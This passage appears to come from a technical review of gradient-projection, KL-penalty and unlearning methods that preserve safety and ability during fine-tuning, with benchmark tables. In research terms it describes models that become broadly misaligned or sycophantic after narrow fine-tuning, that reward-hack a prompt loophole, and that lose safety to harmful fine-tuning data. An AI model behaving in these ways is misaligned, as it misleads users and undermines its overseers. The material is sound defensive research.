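| Helpfulness only | 1.94 | 62.5 | 88.7 | 1.16 | 58.0 | 87.5 |
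| Truthfulness only | 3.17 | 61.7 | 87.5 | 3.70 | 62.9 | 87.9 |
| One mixed gradient | 3.28 | 61.0 | 89.2 | 3.49 | 63.4 | 88.7 |
| Two separate gradients | 3.35 | 63.4 | 90.7 | 3.61 | 63.0 | 87.1 |

With DPO, using two directions gave the best score in all three columns. With SFT, it did no better than using the truthfulness gradient alone or the mixed gradient. The differences are hard to interpret because the paper gives two HHH scores for SFT with two directions, 87.1 in this comparison and 90.0 in the main results. The truthfulness examples seem to matter most, and the evidence for a second direction is weaker.

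### NSPO: protecting what each layer receives

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply the principle behind Gradient Projection Memory to reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, NSPO, aims for updates $\Delta W$ that satisfy $\Delta W K = 0$, where the columns of the matrix $K$ are a layer's inputs on general tasks. They describe these updates as lying in the null space of $K$.

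1. Before training, NSPO passes 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and collects each layer's inputs in $K$.
2. It computes $KK^\top$, whose size depends on the width of the layer and not on the number of tokens. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the general inputs in that direction.
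3. It keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. For eigenvalues of 90, 8 and 0.0001, only the third direction remains available for safety training.
4. During training, it replaces each layer's gradient $G$ with $G\,\hat U\hat U^\top$.

The gradient comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the results are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

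GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, but NSPO drops it and relies on the projection. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour. They prove that a small enough projected step doesn't make the safety objective worse. The proof assumes plain gradient steps, so it doesn't cover Adam's rescaling.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. BFPO trains on both helpfulness and safety preferences, and W-DOOR combines training on refusals with training against harmful answers.

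| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 24.4 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 22.2 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 |

W-DOOR made the model about as safe as NSPO did but halved its score on MATH, a set of competition problems. BFPO preserved mathematical ability but improved safety much less. NSPO did well on both. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the largest loss across seven general benchmarks was 2.9 points, on a test of instruction following.

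These results are stronger than OGPSA's, though the models, training data and tests differ. The mathematics examples used to build the projection came from GSM8K, which was also one of the tests, so MATH and the coding benchmark provide better evidence that the protection extends to other problems. As with OGPSA, no benchmark specifically tested whether the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

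The exact choice of protected directions made little difference. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K when Niu and colleagues built the projection from code alone, and 82.9% when they built it from mathematics alone. Raising the eigenvalue threshold a hundredfold changed the MMLU score by less than 0.1 points. Perhaps different kinds of text use mostly the same strong directions in each layer.

NSPO also adds little computation. A training step on Qwen took 102 seconds, compared with 94 for GRPO without the KL penalty and 129 with it.

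### Were replay and the KL penalty tuned fairly?

The replay baseline in the OGPSA experiments was poorly tuned. Sun and colleagues mixed the 10,000 safety examples with 10,000 general ones from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. The general examples made up most of the tokens, but the paper reports no other ratio. With SFT on Qwen, this replay restored the SimpleQA score to 3.47% but lowered the StrongReject score from 90.5 to 70.4, which should have prompted a test with less replay.

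The replayed answers may also have been unsuitable. Replay lowered the IFEval score to 53.4, from 57.3 without it. It trained the model to imitate UltraFeedback's highest-rated answers instead of its own earlier ones. Replaying answers generated by the original Qwen model would have better tested whether replay preserves what the model could already do.

The OGPSA comparisons don't include a KL penalty on general text. DPO has a built-in pull towards the original model, controlled by $\beta$, but the reported experiments use only one value. A fairer test would give replay and a KL penalty the same 400 reference examples that OGPSA uses, and try several weights and learning rates for each method.

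Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with GRPO, with and without GRPO's usual KL penalty. Without the penalty, GRPO made the model safe, but the model lost general ability. The penalty prevented most of that loss but also removed much of the safety gain. NSPO kept both the safety gain and the general ability. This is useful evidence for projection because all three versions use the same underlying algorithm.

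However, they used a single default weight for the penalty, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A lower weight would allow more safety training and might still preserve most of the model's abilities. GRPO also measures the penalty on the model's answers to the safety prompts, which are the answers that ought to change. A penalty on mathematics, code and ordinary conversation would not directly oppose the safety training. Marek and colleagues found that a KL penalty on unrelated text removed almost all the forgetting in their experiment, so this comparison should include one.

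### Removing knowledge on purpose

A model that refuses dangerous questions still has the knowledge to answer them, and a jailbreak may extract it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. It uses a forget set, such as texts on dangerous biology, and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's ordinary loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after it has forgotten the material. The later methods NPO and SimNPO use a bounded forgetting objective to slow this damage.

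*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats retention as the main task and forgetting as secondary. It defines the forget loss so that lowering it means forgetting more. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. The paper's version of PCGrad projects $g_f$ only if it conflicts with $g_r$, and leaves $g_r$ unchanged. It then adds the two gradients, doing all of this separately for each module of the network.

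They also introduce SAGO, which works on one parameter at a time. If the two gradients have opposite signs for a parameter, SAGO uses the value from $g_r$. Otherwise it uses the value from $g_f$. With equal weights on the two tasks, each entry $i$ of the update is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_{r,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i} < 0,\\ g_{f,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No entry of SAGO's update has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the retain gradient, so to first order the retain loss cannot rise. But SAGO does not guarantee that the model forgets. Suppose the forget gradient is $g_f = (3, 1)$, the retain gradient is $g_r = (-1, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. PCGrad projects $g_f$ to (2, 2) and adds $g_r$, which gives (1, 3). This lowers the forget loss by 0.6 and the retain loss by 0.2. SAGO gives (−1, 1), which also lowers the retain loss by 0.2 but raises the forget loss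 by 0.2.

In one experiment, SAGO's updates did promote forgetting on average. Their mean cosine with the forget gradient was 0.17, compared with 0.29 for PCGrad and 0.50 for simply adding the gradients. Their cosine with the retain gradient was the highest of the three. Xiao and colleagues say theory guarantees this closer alignment, but the guarantee can fail when the gradients agree. For $g_f = (3, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$, SAGO's update has a cosine of 0.89 with the retain gradient and PCGrad's has 0.95.

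### How much ability does unlearning preserve?

The main test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. A lower WMDP score means more forgetting, and guessing gives about 25% on both WMDP and MMLU. The model was Zephyr-7B-beta, and the retain set came from Wikipedia.

| Forgetting objective and method | Biology: WMDP | Biology: MMLU | Cyber: WMDP | Cyber: MMLU |
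|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent, gradients added | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| with PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| NPO, gradients added | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| with PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 |
| with SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 |
| SimNPO, gradients added | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 |
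| with PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 |
| with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 |

For SimNPO on biology, Xiao and colleagues report that the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU score when they simply added the gradients, 94.0% with PCGrad and 96.0% with SAGO. The 44.6% overstates how much ability remained, because it corresponds to an MMLU score of 26.7%, and guessing would score about 25%. Counting only the part of the score above 25%, the model kept about 5% with simple addition, 90% with PCGrad and 93% with SAGO.

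To compare methods fairly, Xiao and colleagues tried to bring each method's forgetting close to the baseline's before comparing MMLU scores. Where necessary, they adjusted the weights on forgetting and retention between 0.1 and 1. The match is fairly good, although in this case the plain method scored 2.1 to 2.6 points lower on WMDP than the others.

WMDP scores can't fall much below 25%, so a model that has only just forgotten the biology will score about the same as one that can no longer answer anything. The plain method may have trained too hard for too long. With a smaller forgetting weight or fewer steps, it might have reached 28% on WMDP with much less damage. RMU, an older unlearning method that doesn't use projection, scored 28.0% on the biology questions and 50.1% on MMLU, so such severe damage was avoidable.

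The paper concludes that the key is gradient geometry "rather than re-balancing losses". But PCGrad also rebalances the losses. In the example, its update of (1, 3) equals $g_f + 2g_r$. A full search over fixed weights, plotted as a trade-off curve, would show whether PCGrad's changing weights do better than fixed ones.

The gap between SAGO and PCGrad is small on WMDP but larger on RWKU, which tests whether a model can forget particular famous people. With NPO, the score on questions about related people was 13.1 when the gradients were added together, 28.4 with PCGrad and 41.7 with SAGO. The original model scored 85.1, so the model lost much of this knowledge even with SAGO. SAGO's best score was 56.9, with SimNPO, but that model also retained slightly more about the people it was supposed to forget than the plain SimNPO model did.

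### Other ways to project the forgetting gradient

*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same one-sided projection for unlearning. It replaces the retain gradient from a single small batch with a running average over recent batches, which reduces noise, but the older gradients in the average become less accurate as the model changes. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison on WMDP biology, GRU scored 42.1% on MMLU, well below PCGrad. However, GRU used NPO and that PCGrad run used gradient ascent, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. With the same forgetting objective, projecting each module separately instead of the whole gradient raised MMLU from 51.0% to 53.0%.

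*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a projection that accounts for Adam's rescaling. The benefit varied greatly between benchmarks. Adding the projection to SimNPO improved one measure of forgetting by up to 62%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where a lower score means more forgetting, it reduced the score by only 0.36%, without harming performance on MMLU.

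Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, make the forgetting gradient orthogonal to the gradient of every example in the retain batch. They found this worked better than projecting against the average of those retain gradients, but they tested it on image classification and speech recognition, not on language models.

Their comparison also avoids rewarding excessive forgetting. They train each model until its accuracy on the forget set roughly equals the original model's accuracy on unseen test data, then compare how well the models do on the test data. A model that had never seen the forget set should do about as well on it as on other new examples, so there is no reason to push accuracy on the forget set any lower.

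## Can safety survive fine-tuning for another purpose?

Fine-tuning can make a safe language model unsafe, even when the new task has nothing to do with safety. The risk is greater for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, because a customer may include harmful examples. Sun and colleagues used projection to protect general ability during safety training. Here, safety is the old ability that needs protection during fine-tuning for another purpose.

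Projection has kept models much safer in some of these experiments and made no difference in others. The best-known method, SafeGrad, also includes a KL penalty, which may account for much of its success.

### How SafeGrad works

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the company has a small set of trusted safety examples, such as harmful requests with safe answers. At every step, it computes the gradient of the customer's task, $g_{\text{user}}$, and an alignment gradient, $g_{\text{align}}$, which comes from a KL penalty on the safety examples.

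If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad projects $g_{\text{user}}$ against $g_{\text{align}}$. Otherwise it leaves $g_{\text{user}}$ unchanged. In both cases it then adds the alignment gradient:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{user}}' + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}.$$

The weight $\rho$ is normally 1. SafeGrad combines its gradients in the same way as EOUPCT, which does so to protect general abilities, so SafeGrad also amounts to a KL penalty whose weight rises when the gradients conflict.

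In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to classify the sentiment of short texts. The customer's data contained 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Defences that needed safety examples were given 100. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
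| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3% |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2% |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 93.6% |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7% |

SafeInstr is a form of replay that mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the two datasets and penalises large changes to the model. BESA teaches the model to behave safely when a secret trigger is present, then adds the trigger to every request. PTST leaves out the safety prompt during fine-tuning and restores it afterwards.

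SafeGrad was the only method that kept safety roughly constant as the share of harmful data rose, though it lowered task accuracy by 0.6 points. It also kept the average rate of unsafe answers low for Llama 3 8B (2.9%) and Qwen2.5 7B (5.8%), and ten safety examples were enough to keep Gemma's rate at 4.6%.

### Is the KL penalty doing most of the work?

Yi and colleagues measured only mild conflicts. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 when none of the data were harmful, −0.05 when 25% were and −0.16 when all were. At a cosine of −0.05, if the gradients have equal length, projection raises the weight on the KL penalty only from 1 to 1.05. If the customer's gradient were 20 times as long as the penalty's, the weight would rise to 2.

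The exact weight doesn't seem to matter much either. Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 only reduced unsafe answers from 4.4% to 3.4%. A KL penalty without projection might therefore have worked almost as well, but the paper doesn't include that test.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad's projection without the KL penalty, using an ordinary imitation loss on the safety examples. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of requests, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr. This is some evidence for projection, but SafeGrad computes an alignment gradient at every step, while safety examples made up only about 9% of SafeInstr's training data. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of safety training.

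### A harder test for SafeGrad

In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeGrad with their own method. They fine-tuned two models on arithmetic problems and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. The table gives averages over four sources of harmful examples.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B: arithmetic | Llama 3.2 3B: harmful answers | Llama 3.2 3B: arithmetic |
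|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% |

SafeGrad worked fairly well on Qwen but badly on Llama, where harmful answers ranged from 51% to 98% depending on their source. The learning rate was five times as high as in Yi and colleagues' experiments, which may have weakened a guarantee that holds only for small steps. The judge and the test requests also differed, so the percentages from the two papers aren't directly comparable. With Lisa, Qwen stayed safe but learned almost no arithmetic.

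SPARD takes an ordinary step first and then measures the safety loss, $L_{\text{safe}}$. If the loss is above a threshold $\tau$, SPARD subtracts $\alpha\, g_{\text{safe}}$ from the parameters, where $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the safety loss and

$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}} - \tau}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2},\ \eta_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

The fraction is the correction that would, to first order, bring the loss back to the threshold, and $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ caps it. For example, if the loss is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the squared length of the gradient is 2, the fraction is $(0.5 - 0.2)/2 = 0.15$.

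SPARD's correction depends on how much damage has built up, while SafeGrad's projection depends only on the angle between the current gradients. SPARD can therefore repair damage from earlier steps even when the latest gradients don't conflict. It took 8% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 54% for SafeGrad. Even SafeGrad's increase is smaller than the doubling or tripling of training time that Zhang and colleagues estimate for such methods.

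### Selective Generalization: seven methods compared

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues suggest in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that it happens because a network stores many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful features similar to it.

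In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent this spread. In one setting, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data. A successful method had to let the model learn the bad medical advice while keeping its answers to other questions good.

The other setting used a small Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In some training examples, users proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at arithmetic but also more sycophantic. It began to confirm false claims, including ones about capital cities and medicine, even when it could give the correct answer. The alignment data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities.

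The following table shows where each method fell on the plots of learning against alignment.

| Method | How it works | Harmful medical advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | Trains on task and alignment data together, sometimes with extra weight on the alignment data | Extra weight improved alignment but reduced task learning | Not enough without extra weight |
| KL penalty | Keeps output probabilities on the alignment data close to the original model's | Best trade-off, along with DPO | Promising |
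| DPO | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | Best trade-off, along with the KL penalty | – |
| Representation constraint | Keeps internal representations of the alignment data close to the original model's | Behind the KL penalty and DPO | Promising |
| Gradient projection | Makes the task gradient orthogonal to the alignment gradient | Behind the KL penalty and DPO | Best position, but uncertain |
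| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter's weight changes onto a subspace meant to represent alignment | Worse than the other plotted methods | Left off the plot because of poor results |
| O-LoRA | Keeps the task adapter orthogonal to an adapter trained on alignment data | Left off the plot because of poor results | Left off the plot because of poor results |

Projection's good result on sycophancy is weak evidence. The method had no obvious setting to vary, so it gave only a single data point, and the error bars across six training runs were wide. The results on medical advice varied much less between runs, so the KL penalty's lead there is more reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) also found that a KL penalty lets a model learn only the narrow behaviour. Without the penalty, training tends towards general misalignment, which achieves a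 lower loss.

O-LoRA's failure is not very surprising, because it separated the new adapter only from one trained on a few alignment examples, and most of the model's good behaviour was probably in its original weights.

### Why did projection do better in the SafeGrad study?

SafeGrad's projection method also adds the gradient of a KL penalty at every step, whereas Azarbal and colleagues tested projection and the KL penalty separately. SafeGrad's success is therefore compatible with their finding that a KL penalty works well.

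The quality of the alignment data may also matter. In the medical experiment, these data came from paired answers, and Azarbal and colleagues later explained that some preferred answers were good only in comparison with the alternatives. Mixed training on these answers slightly worsened general alignment. If the projection used an ordinary loss, it protected the model's ability to imitate flawed answers. A KL penalty on the same text depends less on the quality of the answers because it preserves the original model's predictions.

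The goals also differed. In the SafeGrad experiments, the harmful examples were contamination, and a defence could block them without reducing accuracy on sentiment classification, whereas in the medical experiment the model was meant to learn the harmful advice, so blocking it counted as a failure.

Finally, SafeGrad's safety examples resembled its test requests, since both came from versions of the same collection, BeaverTails, as did the harmful training data. Azarbal and colleagues tested whether protection extended to questions unlike the alignment data.

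### Distant examples protect poorly

This extension often failed. In the sycophancy experiment, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those problems; corrections about more distant subjects did not. Projection can miss abilities outside its reference data, as it did here, and the other methods had the same difficulty.

Azarbal and colleagues studied the effect of distance in a simpler experiment. They taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points, with rules that depended on an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours only for words describing positive emotions, and the model's accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding training examples with one word from another category usually restored the answers for that word but little else. With five words from one category, some of the improvement spread to other categories.

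Negative emotions were the hardest category to protect, while random strings of characters recovered easily. So protection seems to depend on how close the protected behaviour is to the new task, as well as to the alignment data.

Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they chose safety examples by their similarity to the fine-tuning data, which included harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers was 68.8% with the least similar safety examples and 11.4% with fairly similar ones. It rose to 16.6% with the most similar ones, probably because they covered too few kinds of harm. SPARD therefore selects examples for both relevance and variety. With this selection, 9.5% of Qwen's answers were harmful, compared with 15.9% with random safety examples.

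### Projection without safety examples

One can look for the unwanted behaviour in the model's weights instead of choosing safety examples. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, which trains the model twice.

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. In each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the strongest input direction $v$ and output direction $u$ of the weight change.
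3. Discard the adapter and train a new one. At every step, replace each layer's gradient $G$ with $G - (u^\top G v)\,uv^\top$.

For example, if $u$ and $v$ are both (1, 0), GRASP sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged.

GRASP removed all measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth while preserving task performance. These are among the best results for projection against emergent misalignment. But the method assumes that the strongest direction represents the unwanted behaviour rather than the task, which may not be true of other data.

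*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found no benefit from a different weight-gradient projection. Nadaf compared a model's internal activations under instructions describing the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and extracted the directions in which they differed. Removing these directions from the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without projection.

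Removing the same directions from the activations throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer showed the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn. Evidently, the directions that describe a behaviour in the activations can differ from those through which training changes the weights. GRASP takes its directions from the weight change itself, which may explain its success. However, when Nadaf blocked directions taken from the weight changes of other misaligned models, misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

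The first training step gives some warning of misalignment. Nadaf found that a step on insecure code shifted the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. The size of this shift also predicted fairly well which test questions the model would move most on over 375 steps of training. But when measured by cosine, a step on ordinary chat shifted the model slightly more than a step on insecure code, so comparing unrelated datasets this way could make harmless data look more dangerous than harmful data.

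### Better data can compete with projection

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several simpler defences, though not gradient projection. Their most successful method overall mixed 5% ordinary conversations into the training data. They chose conversations that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals.

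The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad medical advice learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Random conversations | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Chosen conversations | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment but also interfered with the task. In another test, a model learning arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped reached 30% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues measured the penalty on the new training data, where the model's predictions had to change. Azarbal and colleagues measured theirs on separate alignment data, which should interfere less with the new task.

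Another approach is to leave out the training examples that most harm safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found that examples with large gradients harm safety more and push the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Filtering them out preserved safety better while keeping task performance competitive, and required no curated safety data. Unlike projection, the method selects examples by the size of their gradients and doesn't measure whether they conflict with safety.

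### Protection during longer training

Some defences weaken as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) limits changes to a few internal features linked to misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned after prolonged training, perhaps through other features or layers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why projection could also fail over time. Even if the first updates avoid directions that affect safety, curvature can steer later updates back into them.

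Stopping fine-tuning early can be a good defence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, the models learned the task before they became misaligned, and early stopping avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. For closed models, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that when models lose safety during fine-tuning on harmless data, the cause is often a poor choice of learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps.

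The same issue arises with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains the model briefly on clean examples and finds the main output directions of the resulting weight changes. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in these trusted directions, whereas most projection methods remove the part that lies in protected directions.

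In a preliminary experiment, Qwen2.5 3B was trained on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, then tested without the loophole to measure its true reward. After two passes through the data, the true reward was 0.00 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.51 to 0.53 with projection. But ordinary training had reached 0.505 before it collapsed, and the best projected run peaked at 0.541. Stopping ordinary training at the right time would therefore have achieved most of the same performance, although the trainer would need a test without the loophole to know when to stop.
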